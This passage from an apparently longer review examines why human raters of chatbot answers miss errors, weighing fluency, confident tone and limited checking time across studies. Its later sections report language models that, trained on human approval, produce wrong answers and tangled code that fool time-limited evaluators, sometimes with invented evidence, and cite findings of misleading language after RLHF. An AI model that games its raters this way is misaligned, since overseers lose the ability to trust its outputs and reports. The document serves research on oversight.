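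The data also don't support the idea that an average of zero hides a benefit for underloaded readers and a harm for overloaded ones. If hard fonts helped able people and hindered the rest, they should have spread the scores out, but the variance was almost the same in both groups (1.45 and 1.44). Hard fonts also didn't help the people who could solve all three puzzles once they had been told that the tempting answers were wrong. These people had the ability and apparently needed only a prompt to think again, so they should have benefited most if the underload account were right. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, later found no benefit on other kinds of puzzle, whatever people's skill with numbers.

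People spent slightly longer on the hard font, 53 seconds against 50, but did not get more answers right. They may have needed the extra time just to make out the letters. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, a reply to Alter and colleagues, distinguishes how easily people can read a problem from how easily an answer comes to mind. The answer "10 cents" comes to mind at once whatever font the problem is in. Similarly, blurring the sentence about Mercury would make it harder to read but would not make its claim seem less obvious.

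These experiments give designers of rating screens little reason to make answers ugly or hard to read. They did not test slow displays, such as a forced delay before the rater can vote, but three extra seconds of reading did not improve accuracy, and a delay gives the rater no new information about which claim to doubt. Poor legibility would also affect both answers in a comparison equally, so it wouldn't remove a difference in how smoothly they are written. On balance, the studies that Meyer and colleagues cite suggest that hard-to-read fonts help people remember what they read, but raters don't need to remember the answers.

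### When ease is a good guide

Reber and Unkelbach make the best case that relying on ease to judge truth might be sensible. They use a standard from the theory of knowledge, that a way of forming beliefs is justified if it yields true beliefs more often than chance would. They argue that most statements people meet are true because speakers usually say what they believe. Some false statements do get repeated, but a fact has one true version and countless false ones, so people should meet the true version more often. True statements also fit together, and people find coherent material easier to process. Experiments make relying on ease look foolish because, unlike ordinary life, they include as many false statements as true ones.

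The argument uses Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a smooth statement is true:

P(true | smooth) = P(smooth | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(smooth | true) × P(true) + P(smooth | false) × P(false)]

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 80 true and 20 false, and 70% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones read smoothly. Then 56 of the 62 smooth claims are true (90%), compared with 24 of the 38 clumsy ones (63%), so a reader is right to trust the smooth claims more.

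Now suppose the chatbot writes its false claims as smoothly as its true ones. Then 56 of the 70 smooth claims are true, or 80%, and 80% of the clumsy claims are true as well. A smooth claim is still far more likely to be true than false, but its smoothness no longer helps a reader judge whether it is true.

Reber and Unkelbach's main calculation has the same feature. They assume that exposure makes true and false statements equally easy to process, so the formula reduces to the share of statements that are true. In their example, 90% of statements are true, and people accept 60% of all statements and judge 58% correctly. People would do equally well by accepting 60% at random, and would be right 90% of the time if they accepted everything. The calculation supports trusting one's sources in general, but it doesn't show that ease helps people separate true statements from false ones. Ease can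 do that only if true statements are easier to process, so the points about repetition and coherence matter more to the case than the formula.

A rater comparing two conflicting answers needs that kind of help. If one says Mercury and the other says Venus, knowing that most chatbot claims are true doesn't help the rater choose between them. The last column of the table shows how often the smoother answer would be right when one answer is true, the other is false, and only one reads smoothly. This again assumes that 80% of claims are true and that 70% of the true ones read smoothly.

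| Share of false claims that read smoothly | Smooth claims that are true | Clumsy claims that are true | Smoother of two conflicting answers is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 63% | 84% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 78% | 86% | 37% |

The bottom row is possible because true answers sometimes need qualifications that false ones don't, as with Venus and its atmosphere. The figures are invented, and none of these studies measured the real ones for chatbots. But a language model can write a false sentence as easily as a true one, so the middle row seems a better guess than the top one. Training that rewards smoothness could also move a chatbot down the table, until trusting smooth text no longer helps raters.

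Feedback can change people's tendency to believe statements that are easy to read. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) gave participants a training phase in which the easily read statements were all false and the hard ones all true. Afterwards, they judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones. The reversal carried over to statements that were easy because of repetition. This suggests that showing raters which fluent answers were wrong would help more than a harder-to-read font. However, ease of reading perfectly predicted falsehood in the training, while raters would have to learn that fluency doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct, which is harder.

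### From single statements to two long answers

Even effects this small can matter for training, because small biases add up when they all point the same way. Suppose two answers are equally convincing, except that one gets a boost of 0.37 standard deviations, the size of the truth effect. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a rater would choose the boosted answer about 60% of the time. With the 0.13 from Reber and Schwarz's colours, a rater would choose it about 54% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters would choose it about 77% of the time. These figures assume that raters have nothing better to go on. If they can see a mistake in one answer, the boost might make no difference.

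Seeing the answers side by side could make the boost larger. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) reviews research on the idea that ease affects judgement mainly when it stands out against something else. Part of the evidence, though, is a 2008 experiment in which clearly printed statements seemed truer after a run of fainter ones, and Aktepe and Heck failed to reproduce that result.

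The effect of ease on judgments of longer text is also uncertain. The truth experiments mostly use trivia that participants are unlikely to know and can't look up, so they have little to judge by except how easy a statement feels to read. A 400-word answer gives a rater much more to judge by, including its reasoning, its examples and any contradictions with the other answer. That might outweigh the effect of ease. But a rater with 48 seconds can't examine all of it, and might fall back on the general impression that the answer reads well.

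## Confident wording and complex wording: a test with crowdworkers

To separate the ease explanation from the confidence explanation, an experimenter has to vary how hard AI answers are to read without changing how sure they sound, and vice versa. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) came close to this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had chatbots write answers that varied in assertiveness or complexity, then compared the errors crowdworkers reported with those the researchers found themselves. Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors in every version. The shortfall was largest for assertive answers, while complexity made little difference.

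### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

Their first experiment measured which faults lower an answer's overall score. It used 900 texts that summarised a news article, described a product or explained how to do something. Four chatbots wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets that supplied the requests.

One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether it contained any of ten errors: factual errors, inconsistency with the request, self-contradiction, irrelevance, repetition, wrong formatting, refusal of a reasonable request, harmful content, acting as if the chatbot were a person or could do things it can't, and bad grammar or spelling. Hosking and colleagues call the last error "fluency", but it is different from ease of reading. Workers saw two texts at a time because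 the researchers expected, but did not test, that five at once would raise cognitive load and lower engagement.

They then used a regression to estimate how much each error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. That could be a sensible judgement, since a refusal gives the user nothing and a summary with one wrong date is still mostly useful. The regression also relied on errors that crowdworkers had reported, so it missed false claims that nobody noticed. Workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), which would tend to shrink the estimated weight of factual errors. The low weight therefore shows that overall scores carry little information about accuracy, though raters may still care about it.

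As an attention check, some pairs included an answer to a completely different request. Workers scored that answer lower more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But they also marked it as having more factual errors and more contradictions, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression seems to have influenced the individual error marks, a pattern psychologists call a halo effect. Raters may therefore not judge accuracy independently, even when asked about it separately.

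### Hidden instructions that changed the style

For the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 answers from five chatbots. Some answers came from the ordinary request alone. For the others, they added one of four instructions that crowdworkers never saw:

- to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic
- to be authoritative and persuasive, as if very knowledgeable
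- to use short words and simple language, as if talking to a child
- to use long words and technical terms, as if an expert

Again, one group scored quality and another marked errors, this time using seven error types because the other three were rare. A third group rated how assertive and how complex each answer was, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each error type to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error.

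| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowd's rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers reported about three times as many factual errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, whereas the researchers found about half as many in the cautious answers. The researchers' figures are rough because they correspond to only about 60 answers per version. The same arithmetic gives errors in 14 of 57 assertive answers and 6 of 48 cautious ones, a difference that could be chance. But even if the two versions were equally accurate, crowdworkers should have reported errors in them at similar rates.

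Crowdworkers may have marked some correct cautious answers as wrong because the hedging made a bad impression, as the misplaced answers had, so the 57% for cautious answers doesn't mean that they found 57% of the errors. If so, caution made them more suspicious but no better at finding mistakes. It's impossible to tell from the rates alone, because they don't show whether crowdworkers and researchers marked the same answers.

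This result fits the confidence explanation. A preference for clear or forceful writing can't easily explain it, because the workers were marking factual errors rather than choosing the answer they liked.

Lack of time may explain why the crowdworkers didn't look further. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so the typical worker must have spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the request and both answers, check each answer for seven kinds of error and give overall scores. That leaves little time for looking things up, which fits the explanation that raters miss errors because checking takes time and effort.

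The ability explanation looks weaker, at least for inconsistency with the request. Crowdworkers reported this error in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers reported it in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the rates were 8.5% and 14.6%. Workers had the information they needed to catch many of these errors. To check a news summary, for example, they only had to compare it with the article on the screen, although this takes time and care when the article is long.

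### Complex answers did not lose

The instruction to write in a more complex way slightly raised quality scores. If raters rewarded ease of reading, it should have lowered them. Across all the answers, quality correlated with both rated complexity (0.53) and rated assertiveness (0.68).

Complexity also made no significant difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported. The researchers found fewer errors in complex answers than in simple ones, but their percentages correspond to 11 of 59 and 15 of 60, so the difference might easily be due to chance.

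The crowd's error rate was a similar share of the researchers' rate for simple answers (20%) and complex ones (24%), but a much smaller share for assertive answers (9%) than for cautious ones (57%). In percentage points, the gap between the crowd's rate and the researchers' was larger for simple answers (19.9) than for complex ones (14.3). That could suggest that easy text hid more mistakes, as the ease explanation predicts, but a gap measured in points also grows when there are more mistakes to miss.

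The positive correlation with complexity is harder to interpret, because raters tended to see simple answers as less assertive and cautious answers as less complex. Complexity might therefore owe its correlation with quality to assertiveness. If the two traits have a correlation of *r*, the relationship between complexity and quality with assertiveness held fixed has the same sign as

0.53 − 0.68*r*

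This is zero when *r* is about 0.78 and negative above that. Hosking and colleagues describe only "some correlation" between the traits, so complexity may well have kept a small advantage of its own. The safer conclusion is that complexity did no visible harm.

This counts against ease as the main driver of ratings, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role. Nobody asked the workers how easy the answers felt to read. The instructions also changed more than difficulty. An adult may dislike being addressed like a child, and a model that writes "as if" it were an expert may sound more knowledgeable as well as harder to follow. Sounding expert could have raised ratings by more than the added difficulty lowered them. That might also be why these workers did not mark down complex text, whereas Oppenheimer's students did when the long words came from a thesaurus.

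### What else changed with the tone

The cautious instruction made answers worse in ways unrelated to tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison and report that including them would not change the conclusions much. The remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong, which probably explains why the researchers found fewer errors in them.

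Some cautious answers were unhelpful. One explained how to make regular gin when the request was for sloe gin. A rater who gives that answer a low score is judging it correctly. Real differences in quality therefore explain part of the correlation between assertiveness and rated quality, but they can't explain the missing error reports.

The wording of the survey may have strengthened the correlation too. To measure assertiveness, the researchers asked crowdworkers how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. People are likely to find a good answer persuasive, so the 0.68 correlation is partly between two judgements of quality. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or good answers seem assertive.

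The standard of comparison is also limited because the "experts" were the three researchers, who knew what they were testing and were not specialists in every topic. They would have to be very wrong for the largest gap, between 2.2% and 24.6%, to disappear, but smaller differences between versions are less reliable.

### Doubt costs more than emphasis earns

The effect of assertiveness seems to come mainly from raters penalising doubt, rather than rewarding certainty. The cautious instruction produced the lowest quality scores in the experiment, while the assertive instruction raised scores only slightly.

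Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found the same asymmetry in four datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. They searched the texts for expressions of certainty ("I'm sure it's...") and doubt ("perhaps it's..."). Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose emphatic texts less often than plain ones, by about the same margin, so they did not favour added certainty. These differences are small, and the counts don't control for accuracy, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were wrong.

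Another of their experiments suggests why emphasis adds so little. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on answers with emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and just as often on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is". They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. By this measure, "Mercury is the hottest planet" already sounds fully confident, and adding "I'm certain" would make people barely more likely to rely on it.

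People seem to want direct answers to practical questions but some balance on moral ones. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a model to find recurring differences between paired answers in seven preference datasets, then estimated how each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 percentage points less likely to win. Among Reddit users, definitive, unqualified answers were 8 points more likely to win. But in PRISM, where people discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, answers with definitive opinions were 8 points less likely to win.

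Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, so their results can't show whether raters missed mistakes. The uncertainty category in HH-RLHF also includes evasive answers, which raters have good reason to reject.

Penalising doubt can make sense even for factual questions. Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chatbots from 2023 to answer multiple-choice questions and state their certainty. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 53% were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A reader would have been right to trust the confident answers more, even though nearly half of them were wrong. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a hidden instruction set the tone, so a confident answer was no longer more likely to be correct. Training that rewards a confident tone could have the same effect.

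### Preferring an answer despite its errors

Raters may also notice a mistake and still vote for the answer. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 5,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to label the answers for 29 properties, including errors at three levels of severity. They then estimated how often an answer would win if it beat its rival on one property and matched it on the rest.

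| Advantage over the rival answer | Chance of winning a user's vote | Chance of winning GPT-4-Turbo's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

Users preferred answers without severe errors, and on knowledge questions this was one of their three strongest preferences. Moderate and minor errors hardly affected their votes. In all nine groups of questions that Li and colleagues highlight, admitting limits was among the three least popular properties, although some of those admissions would have been refusals to answer.

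The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is unfair to the users. The same model labelled the errors and judged the answers, so a mistake it couldn't recognise would be missing from the data and wouldn't count against its judgement. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85.1% of the error labels. The users' figures are more informative on their own, but they don't show whether a user missed an error or noticed it and didn't mind.

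In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) tried to remove that ambiguity. They showed 71 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers pairs of ChatGPT answers about recent events and explained that one answer admitted ignorance while the other gave false information. Workers preferred the false answer in 69.6% of 355 choices. In a second version, 80 other people had to judge whether a statement in their chosen answer was true, with a 30-second wait if they got it wrong. They still chose the false answer 68.3% of the time, and in 85% of those cases they then judged the statement correctly.

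If these workers understood the instructions, they knowingly rewarded a falsehood. Missed errors can't explain that, whether the cause is easy reading, a confident tone or the effort of checking. A preference for real quality doesn't explain it either, because a false report of a recent event is no use to someone who wants to know what happened. Some workers may have been judging which reply looked more like an answer, or skimming a task that paid $0.50. When Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues asked them directly, participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence. But a developer who asked only "which do you prefer?" would have collected labels favouring the false answers.

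### Length and references as signs of quality

Raters might also take features other than tone as signs of knowledge. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators assessed chatbot answers in three rounds, using detailed criteria in the first two and looking for errors in the third. They tended to give higher scores to long, dense, formally structured answers. They often treated a large number of references as a sign of credibility without checking whether the sources existed or were relevant. One evaluator complained that an answer was "too brief" to justify its data, although the researchers considered it clear and complete.

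The evaluators also confused the criteria, for example by treating correctness as depth, and seemed to score by overall impression. In the third round, the questions included invented events and documents. Gemini correctly stated that a supposed UNESCO charter did not exist, then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field as if they answered the question. No evaluator reported a problem.

Oliveira and colleagues can't say how common these habits are, because they had only three evaluators, all from their own team. But the evaluators were academics who knew the study's purpose, so education and forewarning were not enough to prevent the habits. Long, dense answers are also tiring to read, so ease of reading probably doesn't explain the high scores.

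### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Hosking and colleagues' experiment with current chatbots, so their finding that crowdworkers report fewer errors in assertive text still rests mainly on answers from 2023. The researchers found a factual error in about one in five of the ordinary answers. Newer chatbots may make fewer obvious mistakes, which would leave raters with harder errors to find.

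*Style over Substance?* (2026) separates doubt from emphasis more cleanly, in an experiment where GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed confident rewrites of 504 research papers. Adding hedges lowered the scores from all three models. Removing emphatic words made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human preference data show a similar asymmetry, but the models may have learned it from human text or ratings, so this result is not independent evidence about people.

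*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) is the closest recent test with people. The researchers showed 210 participants recordings of a puzzle task in which an AI had to pick the piece that a person described. The participants could not see which piece the AI had picked and had to decide from its message whether to accept the move. With the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece to the messages, and a hedge to the messages for wrong moves, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

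The messages with hedges were only about one word longer than those with descriptions alone, so length can't explain the hedges' additional effect. The experiment supports the idea that people rely heavily on expressed doubt when they can't easily check a claim, though accepting a puzzle move is very different from rating a 400-word answer.

The researchers had placed those hedges themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. In another condition, they placed hedges using the AI's own uncertainty estimates, which identified mistakes only slightly better than chance. Participants deferred to these hedges too, and their decisions did not improve. Teaching chatbots to express more doubt would therefore help raters only if the doubt falls mostly on wrong claims.

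## Evaluators with a time limit, before and after training on human approval

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had so little time per answer that this may explain the errors they missed just as well as the answers' confident tone does. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators a simpler task and more reason to do it well. Each evaluator had three or ten minutes to decide whether a single AI output was correct, and earned more for deciding correctly. The outputs came from small models before and after training on human approval. Evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs, but accepted many more of the wrong ones.

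### Correctness, approval and reward

Wen and colleagues compare three quantities. True correctness is whether the output is right, by a standard too slow or expensive to apply to every output in training. Human approval is whether a person with limited time judges the output right. The training reward is the score that training raises, which usually comes from a reward model.

Training can raise the reward without making outputs more correct. This does limited harm if people notice that the new outputs are no better, because they can reject them. It is worse if human approval rises too, because a developer who relies on human ratings would then conclude that the model had improved.

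For the first task, Wen and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). The passages are mostly science fiction stories and average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Evaluators saw the passage, both options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right.

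For the second task, the model wrote a short program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on inputs of their own.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for question answering. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question, and the general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too little human data to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This score correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The programming model was therefore trained on simulated human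 approval, although real people judged the results.

The evaluators were probably better than typical raters. Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers for the questions and 20 students for the programs, then kept 35 of the freelancers and 10 of the students after a practice round. The people they dropped included some who blindly agreed with the model. They paid $3 for a right verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an output and never judged the same question twice.

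### Higher approval without more correct outputs

Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness hardly improved. Correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result. The table gives the evaluators' results before and after training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both times.

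| Result | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of evaluators who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The increase in evaluators' errors was statistically significant in each set-up, though only just for the ten people who judged programs (p = .049).

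An error rate of 58.5% on two-option questions is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the reason is that Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, so an unsure verdict on a right answer was an error. This can't explain the false positives, because an unsure verdict on a wrong answer counted as correct. The real-quality explanation can't explain them either, because evaluators were judging correctness.

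The figures also allow a rough estimate of what happened to correct outputs. Let *c* be the share of outputs that are correct, *T* the share of correct outputs that evaluators accept, and *F* the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then:

approval = *cT* + (1 − *c*)*F*

error rate = *c*(1 − *T*) + (1 − *c*)*F*

Approval minus the error rate is *c*(2*T* − 1), where *c* is the share of outputs that are correct and *T* is the share of correct outputs that evaluators accept. If *c* stays constant, the change in *T* is (change in approval − change in error rate) / (2*c*). About half of the answers and a third of the programs were correct. By this estimate, acceptance of correct answers fell by about 10 percentage points with the task-specific reward and rose by about 2 with the general reward. Acceptance of correct programs hardly changed.

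The extra approval went almost entirely to wrong outputs. This makes sense for programs, because a correct program passes any valid test both before and after training, so only wrong programs could gain approval. The pattern is harder to explain for answers. If training had just made every argument sound more confident, evaluators should have accepted more correct answers too. This counts against the simplest form of the confidence explanation, but the estimate is too rough to rule it out.

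Evaluators also reported how confident they were. After training, they accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence, but for wrong programs the increase was mainly at 75%. The payments for programs make this caution surprising. A right verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2. If *p* is the chance of being right, full confidence pays more on average whenever

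9*p* + (1 − *p*) > 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which is true for any *p* above one in six. Someone who only wanted to maximise their pay would never have chosen 75%, so these evaluators were probably expressing real doubt. They accepted the programs anyway.

### More effort, more mistakes

Wen and colleagues measured evaluators' effort to test whether the trained models' outputs were so reassuring that evaluators stopped checking. On the questions, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

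Evaluators were already using all the time they had for the questions, so time spent couldn't have shown an increase in effort. It could have shown a decrease, which the underload account predicts. If a smooth argument makes people stop thinking, they should finish early, and these evaluators had a reason to, since they were paid per verdict, not per minute. The 18 extra seconds on programs are only a 3% increase, which is too small to show that people tried harder but makes it unlikely that they tried much less. The number of tests is better evidence of this than the time, since a person can spend ten minutes on a program without checking anything.

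These results are strong evidence against the idea that raters miss errors because they try less hard when text is easy to read, at least when they have a few minutes and earn more for accuracy. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that ease of reading inflates ratings. An evaluator could search a story for three minutes, find nothing decisive, and then accept the argument because it read well. Ease would then affect the verdict without reducing effort, so the effect would not show up in the time spent or the number of tests.

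### Harder to read, but accepted more often

The programs test the ease explanation more directly, because the wrong ones became harder to read after training. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and a higher cyclomatic complexity (a count of the separate paths through a program). If evaluators took ease of reading as a sign of correctness, they should have rejected more of these programs, but the false positive rate rose by 18 points.

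Wen and colleagues examined evaluators' comments and tests to find out why. Before the model was trained on human approval, evaluators could often follow the structure of its programs and see where they went wrong. After training, evaluators struggled to follow the programs and relied on running tests, which incorrect programs now passed more often. Accepting a program that has passed several tests is reasonable, even when the program turns out to be wrong.

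Ease of reading therefore can't explain why evaluators accepted more wrong programs. Training changed both how hard the code was to read and how often it passed simple tests, so we can't conclude that difficulty made the programs more convincing. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could rewrite the trained model's programs in a clear style without changing what they do, then see whether evaluators catch more of the errors. If they did, the difficulty of reading would be part of the problem, as the overload account predicts.

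Human preference doesn't explain why the training reward favoured tangled code either, because the reward came only from two automatic tests. Output can become hard to follow even when the reward is true correctness. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

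Wen and colleagues also tried training on true correctness, and had people judge the results for 160 of their questions. The outputs became correct more often, while approval rose only slightly or even fell, and false positives rose much less than with the original rewards. Evaluators became more confident and better calibrated on programs, but found many of the arguments unconvincing and chose "not sure". So rewarding correctness doesn't necessarily produce outputs that people can check.

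By contrast, the arguments for wrong answers about stories contained fewer contradictions after training, and evaluators found their evidence more convincing, though it was sometimes invented. Coherent text is usually easier to read, which might have helped persuade evaluators. But consistency and evidence are also legitimate reasons to believe an argument, and Wen and colleagues did not measure how easy the arguments were to read.

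### Would more time have helped?

If evaluators made errors because checking takes time and effort, they may have been unwilling to check or may have lacked the time. Unwillingness is an unlikely cause here, given the payment for accuracy and the effort data, which leaves the time limit. Every evaluator had the same limit for a given task, so Wen and colleagues can't say whether a longer one would have reduced the errors. Other studies of the same passages provide some of the missing evidence.

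A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*), so an evaluator with three minutes can't read most of it. Pang and colleagues had annotators answer the questions with and without a time limit. When annotators had 45 seconds to search the passage and answer, most of them were wrong on half of the questions. That limit is close to the 48 seconds that He and colleagues' professional annotators typically took to make a preference judgement. With no time limit, the majority answer of three new readers was right on 89.1% of that harder half and 93.5% of all questions. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers had discarded questions on which untimed readers disagreed. Still, lack of ability can't explain most of the errors about stories, because ordinary readers can answer these questions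 if they have time to read.

A little more time may not be enough to make evaluators more accurate. In a pilot for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), varying the limit between 60 and 120 seconds made virtually no difference to accuracy. In the main experiment, which had a 90-second limit, people who spent longer on average were no more accurate. Showing them short extracts that a writer had picked from the passage as evidence did help. This fits the prediction that people catch more errors when checking is easier, and suggests that a minute spent reading the right part of a story helps more than an extra minute of searching.

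In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had five minutes and the same kind of extracts. Without any arguments to read, they chose the right one of two options about 75% of the time and the wrong one 17% of the time, and abstained on the other 8%. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did much worse, with error rates above 40% even before the model was trained on human approval. The comparison is loose, because Parrish and colleagues had kept only the better half of their judges and did not count abstentions as errors. But it is consistent with the idea that evaluators needed help finding the evidence as well as more time.

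The evaluator's skill also matters. When Bowman and colleagues gave five people five minutes per question and no AI help, one answered 89% correctly while the other four averaged 49%. Since everyone had the same limit, some people may be much better at finding what they need in a long text. Time and ability are hard to separate here, because a fast reader can check things that a slow reader has no time for.

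The two explanations, limited ability and the time and effort of checking, are even harder to separate for programs. Wen and colleagues did not give their students unlimited time, so there is no equivalent of the 93.5%. More time would have let the students run more tests, but a test reveals an error only if it uses an input on which the program fails. Choosing such an input requires some understanding of the problem, and an evaluator who lacks it could spend another hour without finding the mistake. Both explanations therefore remain plausible for programs.

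An experiment that did vary the time available suggests that more time helps modestly. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants evaluated the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better when they had sufficient time (p < .001). But even with sufficient time, participants with continuous access to an AI model scored lower on evaluating trustworthiness than those with no access (34.0% against 44.3%). Participants evaluated sources rather than choosing between AI answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about raters.

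### A dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues' evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people is weaker than their evidence about people's judgement. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither the reward models nor the model being trained had the information needed to answer the questions correctly.

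The reward models scored each answer without access to the passage, so they could learn how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the text. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage. By another AI model's estimate, that was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The model in training could hardly become more accurate, so the only way left to increase its reward was to argue more persuasively.

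Chandna and colleagues first ran the original code and reproduced the original pattern, in which the general reward rose while correctness fell slightly. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model of similar size, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, the reward rose and correctness increased from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, correctness stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The missing text was therefore not the only cause, and the pattern may depend on the model or on how the researchers worded its instructions.

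Wen and colleagues told their critics that they left information out deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to read long sources either. This is a fair point about hurried raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer the question. A developer who wanted right answers would avoid doing that if possible. The critique is convincing on this point, and the size of the effect in Wen and colleagues' experiment is a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF would produce.

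The evidence about the evaluators still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the outputs were produced. Evaluators who were given the whole passage and had money at stake accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and it appears nobody else has.

Their criticism of the programming task is milder. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged denser code. If so, a technical limit partly explains why the programs became harder to read. Either way, evaluators accepted more wrong programs when the code was harder to read.

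*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. RLHF also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims, on a test set in a marketplace setting. This supports the worry that training can make answers more satisfying but less honest, but a satisfaction rating doesn't show whether someone could have found an error in three minutes.

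Wen and colleagues' study covered only two tasks, and both of its models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Its evaluators also judged one output at a time, whereas raters usually compare two.

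## What 137,000 votes in a French chatbot arena reward

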